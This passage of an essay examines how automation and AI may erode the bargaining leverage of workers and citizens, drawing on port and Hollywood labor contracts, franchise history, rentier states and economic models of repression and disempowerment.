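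| Who strikes | Port's loss per day | Days until replaced | Total loss | Loss per striker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 office workers | $100,000 | 10 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 20 guards | $1 million | 10 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| 20 guards, if a machine can take over after a day | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | $50,000 |

The office workers give up $300,000 in pay for each day of the strike, three times what the port loses, while the guards give up only $6,000. The port would pay at most its total loss to prevent a strike, so a real settlement would be lower. The guards still have the stronger position because they work at a chokepoint, a place that everything has to pass through.

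In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were in a labor dispute with their employers. They make up roughly 2% of the workforce but control the terminal gates. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports the employers' estimate that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo. The employers reached a tentative deal before any strike began, according to Reuters' *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (2026).

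Partial automation can strengthen a chokepoint, because each remaining worker can stop far more output than before. But the employer can also see exactly which jobs to automate next. At $600 a day for each guard's job, the machine in the last row of the table would be too expensive to replace the guards in normal times, but the port might still keep one in reserve to outlast a strike.

### The Pacific coast sells its work rules

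By the 1950s, longshoremen on the US Pacific coast, who load and unload ships, had won rules that limited the size of loads, set minimum crew sizes and required some cargo to be handled more than once. These rules got in the way of new equipment, including the shipping container. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how Harry Bridges and the other leaders of what is now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) decided that they couldn't hold out forever and chose to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

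The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers "utilize labor-saving devices" and stop hiring "unnecessary men", but barred them from making individuals work at an unsafe or exhausting pace. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed longshoremen pay for a certain number of hours each week if machines reduced their work. The rest went to other benefits, and the agreement allowed for compulsory early retirement.

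The guarantee didn't cover work lost because trade declined, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. Each day of a forbidden stoppage could cost the fund up to $13,650, about a full day's contribution. The union also gave up much of its ability to stop work on short notice. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new machine, employers could use the size they wanted, and longshoremen had to keep working until the dispute was settled.

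FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, and the fund was worth about 15% of that. Longshoremen also got raises, so their full share was larger, but employers probably kept most of the gain. The union may have accepted too little because nobody in 1960 knew how much money containers would save.

Trade grew quickly in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and longshoremen never needed the pay guarantee during the first agreement. Containers later reduced their work, and disputes over them contributed to a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972. Air Freight News reports that Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union who took part in the 1960 talks, concluded in 1979 that the longshoremen's setback was "only temporary". Fairley had an interest in defending the deal, but Pacific coast longshoremen did become some of the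 best-paid manual workers in the country.

His verdict applies only to those who stayed. The pay guarantee covered men who were fully registered in 1960. Partly registered "B" men, who got work after the fully registered men had taken their pick, couldn't claim the agreement's benefits, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. The agreement also did nothing for people the ports would otherwise have hired later. As with the English bootmakers, established workers were fairly safe, and the shrinking of the trade mostly hurt people who never got into it.

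The union found it hard to reverse course afterwards. In 2019, the employers' association defended an automation project at the Port of Los Angeles as part of a tradition that began with the 1960 agreement, and pointed to more recent contracts that had allowed automation (Pacific Maritime Association, 2019).

### The East and Gulf coasts hold out

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union on the East and Gulf coasts, has resisted automation much harder. In October 2024 its members struck for three days. Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025) reports that shipping prices jumped and cargo backed up at about three dozen ports. The strike ended when employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, but the two sides didn't settle automation until January 2025. Between the two agreements, President-elect Donald Trump publicly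 took the union's side on automation, so the strike wasn't its only source of leverage.

The *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' group, runs until September 30, 2030. The top basic wage was $39 an hour before the strike, rose to $54 in October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029. New workers now start at $30 and need four qualifying years to reach the top rate.

The contract bans "fully-automated" terminals and cargo equipment, but defines the term as "devoid of human interaction". On a literal reading, one person supervising dozens of machines would be enough to comply. Other clauses protect more jobs by barring employers from using remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. Employers can use them in the yard, but each crane needs its own operator when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

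Before introducing most other new technology, the employer must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle whatever remains. If it fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. After about seven months plus the hearing, the employer can go ahead on the arbitrator's terms. The procedure therefore mainly delays the technology, though an employer in a hurry may offer the union a good deal to avoid the wait. Under the 1960 agreement, the employer could make changes before disputes over them were settled.

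An employer that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, about the basic daily pay of 23 workers at the current top rate. A terminal that saved more than that could profit from breaking the rules. But if the employer refuses to admit the violation, the union can stop work, so the rules still depend on the union's ability to hurt the employer by striking.

### What writers and actors won on AI

Hollywood's writers and actors struck for months in 2023, partly over AI. The writers won a rule that AI output doesn't count as a writer's work, which stops studios from using it to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. DLA Piper (2023) notes that the writers' union can also challenge the use of their scripts to train AI. The actors won pay for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer. A studio that uses one has to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person, according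 to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. That removes much of the saving from replacing an actor with a copy.

Both unions signed new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers kept their 2023 protections but gained little on AI beyond a requirement that companies notify the union if they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the companies don't have to agree to any (Writers Guild of America, *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, 2026).

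The actors got more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes new limits on synthetics, which are AI-generated performers not based on any identifiable actor. Studios state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", including when compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If a studio breaks its commitments, the union can seek damages larger than a human performer's pay.

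TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* points out that nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects negotiation and arbitration over a synthetic performer to take about a month, and hopes the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. The studios refused to consider a simpler idea, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required producers to pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role.

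Another new clause bars studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this clause, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, much as the port in the earlier example could keep a machine in reserve. The clause doesn't cover synthetics, which only the weaker rules above restrict.

The raises were smaller in 2026 than in 2023. The table's figures come from the unions' summaries, DLA Piper's account, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

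| Contract | First raise in most minimum rates | All raises combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, 2023 | 5% | 13.0% in three raises |
| Writers, 2026 | 1.5% | 10.9% in four raises |
| Actors, 2023 | 7% | 15.2% in three raises |
| Actors, 2026 | 3% | 12.6% in four raises |

These figures alone are weak evidence that AI has reduced the unions' leverage. Prices had risen unusually fast before the 2023 contracts, and in 2026 the writers put health insurance first, winning a projected $280 million in new company contributions. But the Writers Guild says the industry has contracted and jobs have become scarcer, which weakens any strike threat. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that an actors' strike never seemed likely and that about 19% of eligible members voted on the deal. The studios did want a fourth year of labor peace, and SAG-AFTRA's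 *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed to it only once the studios had made it worthwhile.

### From coal to oil

Employers and governments can also get around a chokepoint by switching to a different input. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that they did this with coal. From the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal from a limited number of mines along a few railway lines. Miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off most of a country's energy, and Mitchell thinks this helped them win voting rights and welfare programs. Miners also worked underground in small groups, where managers couldn't easily watch them.

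Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. They worked above ground under supervision, and pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railway crews had done for coal. If dockers in one port struck, a tanker could sail to another. After the Second World War, American aid under the Marshall Plan helped Western Europe switch to oil, and Mitchell argues that one purpose was to weaken the miners.

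The main objection is that governments had other reasons to choose oil. It was cheap in the 1950s and 1960s, and cars and aircraft couldn't run on coal. Europe would probably have burned far more oil even if its miners had never struck. Oil has chokepoints too. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. Mitchell argues convincingly that the layout of an energy system affects what its workers can demand, but it is harder to show that governments chose oil to weaken the miners.

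Britain provides clearer evidence of intent. In late 1973 miners refused to work overtime, and the government put much of industry on a three-day week from January 1974 to save electricity. When a full strike loomed that February, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election and lost. A few years later, a group led by the Conservative politician Nicholas Ridley recommended preparing for the next strike by building up coal stocks at power stations, arranging to import coal, and equipping power stations to burn oil as well. When the miners struck in 1984, the government had large stocks, power stations burned much more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike collapsed after a year. Oil could help defeat the miners even if it cost more than coal, as long as supplies outlasted the strike.

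AI could play the same role in an office. A company might prefer its human staff in normal times and still use AI to get through a strike, accepting worse work for a few weeks. A union that looked only at how many jobs AI had replaced would overestimate its own strength.

### How a contract wears out

The dockworkers', actors' and writers' contracts all expire in 2030. In the first section's example of a $100-a-day job, the worker could earn $40 elsewhere. If a contract bans the machine, the wage can stay at $70. Suppose the machine's price falls from $60 to $40 a day while the contract is in force. When the ban ends, the wage drops straight to $40 unless the union can win another ban. The contract was worth $20 to $30 a day to the worker while it lasted, but it did not slow the fall in the machine's price.

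It may even have sped up that fall. At 2,000 hours a year, the dockworkers' raise takes the top basic wage from $78,000 to $126,000. A machine that costs $100,000 a year and replaces one such job would have lost money before the strike but will save money by 2029, if the rules allow it. Terminal operators and equipment makers therefore have more reason to get one ready, as manufacturers did with the power loom when weavers' pay was high.

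Competitors outside the contract can also weaken a union's leverage. The dockworkers have limited this problem by bargaining for container ports from Maine to Texas at once, so a shipping company can't easily move to another port. Actors are more exposed because their contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a start-up that makes films entirely with AI doesn't have to sign. Even the studios can move into formats that the usual terms don't fully cover. If they start making many micro-dramas (short shows filmed for phones), the actors' union can ask for talks, but if those fail, it can only publish advice to performers.

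In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea warned the company not to bring humanoid robots into its factories without the union's agreement. Hyundai had just announced that it would start using a humanoid robot called Atlas in 2028 at its non-union plant in the US state of Georgia. The union may be able to keep robots out of Hyundai's Korean factories, but that could give the company a reason to make more of its cars in Georgia.

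### What delay can buy

A temporary advantage can still be worth having if workers exchange it for something that lasts. East Coast dockworkers did this in November 1960, when arbitrators ordered employers to pay into a fund for every ton of cargo in containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents on conventional ships and a dollar on ships built mainly for containers, so employers paid more as they mechanized. The current contract includes this royalty, along with similar ones added in 1971 and 1977. The money pays for extra wages and health care.

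The royalty has held up better than the Pacific coast's fund because it grows with the use of the technology and didn't end in 1966. Its main weakness is that the rate is still a dollar, which buys less than a tenth of what it did in 1960. The "Tilly Tax" would have worked much the same way, but the actors couldn't get it.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. A union can win the most in exchange for accepting a machine when the machine already saves the employer money but the employer still can't operate without the union's members. Before the machine saves money, the employer has little reason to make concessions. The studios were roughly in this position on synthetics, whose use they regarded as hypothetical. Once the employer can operate without the members, the union has nothing left to threaten. The period between these two points has lasted more than sixty years on the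 docks, but it could be much shorter with AI. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in little more than a year, while the new Hollywood contracts last four years.

The royalty has also survived because dockworkers could still stop the ports each time a contract expired. If machines ran the ports alone, employers would have little reason to renew the royalty. This is an example of the commitment problem. Shares in the business might last longer than a promised payment if the law protected them.

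Laws can also bind employers who never signed a union contract. In 2024, California passed a law, backed by the actors' union, that also covers performers outside the union. It voids a contract term that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica if the term is vague about how the replica will be used and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. The law stays in force when a union contract expires, but legislators can repeal it. A union that can no longer stop production will need another way to influence them.

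## Does political influence depend on being needed?

Governments need people too. They need taxes to pay officials, workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight, and people have used those needs to win votes, schools and legal protection. Several writers on AI now worry that this leverage will disappear along with workers' leverage over employers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers make concessions to people who can withhold taxes, work or military service, or who can disrupt public order.
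2. Once AI does most of the work, rulers can get their money from the companies that own it, and can eventually fight with machines.
3. Automated surveillance and policing contain the disorder that people could still cause.
4. Rulers then have little reason to grant new rights or to respect old ones.

We can test only the first step against history, because the other steps are not about the past. People who pay taxes, work or serve in the military have leverage because they are useful. Disorder can give people leverage even when they are not useful, since a crowd with no jobs can surround a parliament as easily as a crowd of skilled workers.

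### Why elites shared the vote

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, asked Parliament to let more men vote. He opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that fear of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote.

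An elite that fears revolution could pay people not to revolt, but it faces a commitment problem because it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable promise, since it lets them set taxes themselves.

To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose a revolution would leave each poor person $60 a year better off, the elite can transfer at most $100 a year to each of them, and people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A revolution is then worth $600 to each poor person. The vote is worth $1,000, because a poor majority would collect the $100 every year. The promise of a transfer is worth $100 now, plus $100 in each later year when the poor could threaten a revolution again.

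| Chance of a credible threat in any later year | Most the promise is worth | How the elite prevents a revolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $190 | Extends the vote |
| 30% | $370 | Extends the vote |
| 60% | $640 | Pays, and keeps power |
| 90% | $910 | Pays, and keeps power |

The poor win the right to vote when they can only rarely threaten the elite. If they are organized well enough to threaten it most years, they can trust it to keep redistributing money to them, so it can avoid giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919.

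In this theory, the poor have leverage because they could overthrow the government, whether or not they are productive. AI that took all their jobs would therefore not by itself remove that leverage. But the theory also assumes that once the poor have the vote, nobody can take it away, and the argument about AI is largely about whether someone could.

The timing of reform fits the theory fairly well. Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote in the 1850s, when the country was calm, but the Commons wasn't interested. It passed a large extension in 1867, after a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park. Swedish conservatives gave way in 1918, with revolutions under way in Russia and Germany. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats of revolution also led to early reform in nineteenth-century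 Europe and in Africa.

One of the three main rival explanations is that elites came to see exclusion from the vote as unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't explain why Sweden and Germany waited so much longer than Britain and France. They accept that changing values mattered most when British women won the vote after the First World War. Women are half of all adults, so this is a big exception.

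Another explanation is that parties wanted new voters. In 1866 the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal bill to extend the vote, and a year later he passed a more generous one that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was chasing votes, because the number of voters grew by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the Conservatives' rural strongholds, and the party lost the next election. But politicians can misjudge an election, and even by their account each party wanted to write the reform before its rival did. Party competition explains much of who benefited from the reform, though unrest probably explains its timing.

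The last rival explanation is that the middle class pushed to extend the vote because it wanted allies against the landowners. Acemoglu and Robinson think all three explanations played some part. None of the three depends on how much the new voters' work was worth.

### What the Swing rioters won, and for whom

The unrest before the 1832 reform included riots by people who were losing their work to machines. Farm laborers in southern and eastern England used to earn up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker do about five times as much. Laborers in Kent began to riot in August 1830, and the disorder spread to 45 counties in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities.

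Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify parishes with threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. After adjusting for population and other differences, they found that each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

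Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by how much heavy clay soil they had. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and the amount of clay helps predict where farmers grew wheat. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots. This method gives an estimate of more than six extra riots per machine, though I would not take that number literally.

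The advertisements and surveys recorded only some of the machines, so each one in the data probably represents several, but the direction of the effect is still convincing.

Fewer riots happened near industrial towns, where laborers could find other work. Once they lost their jobs, the rioters had no leverage over farmers in winter, but they also had less to lose. If AI took most jobs at once, people would have no other work to find, which on this evidence would make unrest more likely.

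The riots also seem to have influenced voters. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election. Voters who had seen the violence at close range were more likely to elect reformers. Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots gave the Whigs, the party of reform, their majority.

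That conclusion may go too far. *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) finds that it depends on estimates two to five times as large as those from a simpler method, and that the gap comes from ignoring how the effect of riots varied from place to place. The riots probably won the reformers some seats, but it isn't clear that they decided the election.

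Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied an earlier Commons vote on reform, in March 1831, which the reformers won by one vote. Peaceful campaigning, public support and some members' hopes of gaining seats for their areas all mattered a good deal. Violence in towns influenced members somewhat, but violence in the countryside did not.

The laborers got very little. Courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. The 1832 reform raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote, and most farm laborers didn't get one until 1884. They may have had more success against the machines. An earlier draft by Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that farmers in the areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades. Disorder gave the laborers leverage, but they had no control over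 who received the concessions.

### Armies that needed everyone

Military service is a more direct case of being needed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways let states move and feed millions of soldiers, and armies grew enormously. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made large armies less useful, and they shrank.

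Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass armies led to heavy taxes on the rich. A government that forced poor men to fight had to answer the complaint that rich men were staying at home and profiting from the war. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their top rates much less.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments didn't tax the rich heavily just because wars were expensive, since earlier wars fought with small armies were also costly but didn't lead to such high rates. In a study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, they found that mass mobilization for war raised top rates, while giving more people the vote had little effect. The small effect of the vote is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the vote is a promise of redistribution.

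The shrinking of armies also provides limited evidence of what happens when a government stops needing people for something. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Its top income tax rate was 70% in 1980 and 37% in 2021, but nobody lost the right to vote as a result of the draft ending. Many other things pushed tax rates down in those years, including competition between countries for investment. Still, the episode suggests that people who are no longer needed might lose economic concessions well before they lose formal rights.

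### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. It is the closest existing example of a government that can do without most of its people's labor.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries without oil. Heavily dependent countries, such as Nigeria or Kuwait, scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale. Ross argued that governments with oil money can collect little tax, so they face less pressure to give taxpayers a say, and that they can spend the money on winning supporters and on security forces.

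Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Since oil producers might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil, and some results suggested the opposite.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments took over the industry, oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, a valuable resource protects rulers when the rulers receive the income. For AI, the equivalent question is how much of the profit governments can collect, and from how many companies.

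Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. It also cites Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

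This is encouraging for countries that are democracies now, but Norway never stopped needing its people. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, so most of it still comes from taxes on everything else, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. The country's history shows that good institutions can survive a huge windfall, but it can't show whether they would survive if voters had no work to offer.

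Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been very poor in the early 1970s. By 2010 child deaths had fallen from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan didn't need his people's taxes, but he faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970 and needed to keep them from joining it, so he spent heavily on public services.

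Being needed isn't enough to give people influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar but can't vote, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. The country needs foreign workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them.

### Three versions of the argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system ever trying to seize power. The paper argues that governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people at every level. Taxpayers fund them, soldiers and police protect them, and human officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. Replacing these people with AI would gradually remove that dependence, and competition with other countries would push governments to do it.

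Elections might continue, but they would matter less if politicians relied on AI to advise them and to write and interpret laws. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could weaken people further. Someone who lives on government payments has nothing to withhold from the government, which can threaten to stop paying.

Kulveit and colleagues draw their historical evidence from rentier states and from the work of Charles Tilly, who traced representative government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. This evidence concerns why rulers grant or withhold political rights. It includes no established democracy that became undemocratic because it had stopped needing its citizens, so the claim that existing rights would erode is much less certain than the claim that new ones would be hard to win.

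Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, they argue, a government gains nothing by paying for schools, and a company gains nothing by paying wages. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that afflicts many oil states. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out, whereas oil eventually does, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

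Sources of government revenue could show whether states are coming to depend on AI companies rather than on their citizens' work. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If AI companies came to provide as large a share as oil does in Norway, or the 75% that it provides in Saudi Arabia, governments would have started to resemble rentier states.

The argument works best for autocracies. Elected governments pay for many things that bring in no money, such as care for people who will never work again, because voters want them. *The Intelligence Curse* partly accepts this. It says democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and a later essay in the series says that incentives push societies in a direction but don't determine where they end up.

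*AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) makes a narrower argument that applies even if everyone is still needed. If AI makes incomes much more unequal, rich people can buy more political influence, and everyone else may lose faith in democracy. A weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality, which gives the rich still more influence. This cycle could start long before full automation. A later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), recommends stronger unions, taxes that don't favor machines over workers, and limits on money in politics.

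Their argument relies on the claims that weakening democracy increases inequality and that great wealth buys political influence. The first claim is doubtful. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy doesn't reliably reduce after-tax inequality, so weakening democracy might not increase it much. The second claim is easier to believe.

### Police and soldiers who can't refuse

The historical evidence that people gained political influence by threatening disorder is stronger than the evidence that they gained it by paying taxes or working. The case for worrying about AI therefore depends heavily on whether automated policing can contain disorder.

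Kulveit and colleagues explain that human security forces limit a ruler in two ways. The ruler can't treat the population too badly, because soldiers and police have families in it. They can also refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had been ordered to fire on crowds joined the revolution instead, and the tsar fell within days. If machines that reliably obeyed the ruler replaced human forces, both limits would disappear.

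AI surveillance may already be helping governments suppress unrest. The economist Martin Beraja discusses this use of AI in a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, which draws on *AI-tocracy*, his study with three colleagues. The study found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But the governments still needed human police to act on what the cameras recorded.

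Drago and Laine draw a comparison with bronze and iron weapons. Bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite could afford them, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole populations, so power spread. They worry that cheap autonomous drones will make armed uprisings hopeless. But cheap drones could also help uprisings, since rebels could afford them. The outcome probably depends less on the price of a drone than on who controls the factories, software and communications networks.

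Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model the choice a government run by capital owners would face when workers might revolt. Workers who join a revolt give up their wages, and if it succeeds, they take over the capital. If the government does nothing to prevent a revolt, its chance of surviving is labor's share of income divided by capital's share, then divided by β, which measures how rewarding a successful revolt would be (this is not the β in the wage formula). If β is 2, the government has a 75% chance of surviving when labor's share is 60%, and a 12.5% chance when labor's share is 20%.

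In this model, workers become more dangerous as they become less needed, because they have less to lose. Owners as a group would prefer less automation than the market produces, to lower the risk of revolt. They can avoid limiting automation by paying workers off or repressing them. Paying workers off gets more expensive as automation spreads, while repression costs a fixed share of output, so the government chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak. In Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model, a strong and frequent threat led to welfare payments, but that model didn't let the elite use force.

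The same reasoning applies to owners deciding whether to overthrow an existing democracy. Let s be capital's share of income, t the tax rate that voters set, R the share of output that repression costs, and χ the chance that repression fails. Owners keep (1 − t)s under democracy and can expect (1 − χ)(s − R) after a coup. If machines do the same share of tasks in both cases, owners prefer a coup when t is above 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R/s). The table shows this threshold when repression has a 10% chance of failing.

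| Capital's share of income | If repression costs 20% of output | If repression costs 5% of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 55% | 21% |
| 60% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 33% | 16% |
| 100% | 28% | 15% |

Full automation cuts the tax rate that owners will tolerate from 55% to 28%. Cheaper repression cuts it to 21%, even if workers still earn 60% of all income, so on these numbers AI policing is a greater threat to people than AI that does their jobs.

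These figures aren't forecasts. Rich countries typically collect about a third of national income in taxes, so the right-hand column implies that capital owners there would already want a coup if repression were that cheap. The model leaves out many of the obstacles to a coup, including courts, officers who refuse to take part, disagreements among owners, and the many people who both work and own capital.

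Governments have also made different choices in similar situations. Acemoglu and colleagues note that when miners in Mexico feared losing their jobs to machines, the state used force against them, whereas American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. American miners could vote in elections, though the country also needed the coal.

### Could voters who produce nothing keep their rights?

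Elections and courts don't require anyone to be productive. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a judge doesn't ask whether a plaintiff has a job. Democracies have also been very durable in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975. If AI makes countries much richer, that should help their democracies survive.

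Every rich democracy so far has depended on its citizens' work. A general who seized power in one would have needed millions of people to keep working in offices, power stations and barracks, and they could have refused. In March 1920, a coup in Berlin collapsed within days because workers went on a general strike and civil servants ignored the new government's orders. AI that could do those jobs would take away this defense, so the record of rich democracies may be a poor guide to how long one would last without it.

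But to succeed, the leaders of a coup need soldiers, officials and judges to cooperate, or AI systems that will obey them and not the lawful government. While many people still hold those posts, citizens can use elections and courts to decide who controls the AI systems that might replace those people. That gives people whose work is losing its value a reason to act early.

It also matters who would gain the power that ordinary people lost. Kulveit and colleagues worry that eventually nobody would be in charge, as companies and governments handed decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues worry that owners would gain the power, and Drago and Laine worry that a few companies and states would. There is far more evidence for the danger of rule by a small group, since many have ruled without the consent of the rest, from Equatorial Guinea to the British Parliament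 before 1832, while history has no example of a state that no human controlled. The lack of precedent doesn't rule out such a state, because nobody could have handed a government to machines before.

Small groups also quarrel, which has often helped outsiders. Disraeli extended the vote in 1867 partly because the Liberals would otherwise have done it on their terms. Rival politicians or companies might court people who no longer work, as long as those people's votes still help decide who wins. A single group that controlled the automated police and army would have no such reason to court anyone.

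## Can ownership and votes replace labor as leverage?

People who can't sell their work could still own some of the machines, or vote for a share of what the machines earn. Ownership and voting already support many people who don't work, including shareholders and pensioners, so there is some evidence on how well each lasts.

### Who owns capital now

Very few households could live on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel break down the publicly traded shares that American households held in 2023.

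| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
| --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 66% of families owned their home and 54% had a retirement account, with a median balance of about $87,000. The median family's wealth was $192,900.

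A typical full-time American worker earned about $62,000 in 2025. The table shows the yearly return a household would need to replace that wage without using up its savings.

| Household wealth | Return needed |
| --- | --- |
| $87,000 (median retirement account) | 71% |
| $192,900 (median family, including its home) | 32% |
| $1.24 million | 5% |
| $1.55 million | 4% |

A cautious investor might hope for a return of about 4% after inflation. Only a little over one in ten American families had at least $1.55 million in wealth in 2022, and for many of them that included their home.

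Median household wealth in Britain was £293,700 in 2020–22, according to the Office for National Statistics, so replacing a full-time wage of about £39,000 would take a return of 13%. That looks better than the American case, but the British wealth figure includes the value of pensions that employers have promised, which the American one leaves out. Across all British households, property made up about 40% of wealth, private pensions 35%, and savings and investments outside pensions only 14%.

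Full automation could raise returns on capital a lot. In Korinek and Suh's simulations the return reached 40%, which would give the median American family $77,000 a year if all its wealth were in productive capital. But about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and as Trammell and Patel point out, a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. The result would be similar if the gains went to today's shareholders.

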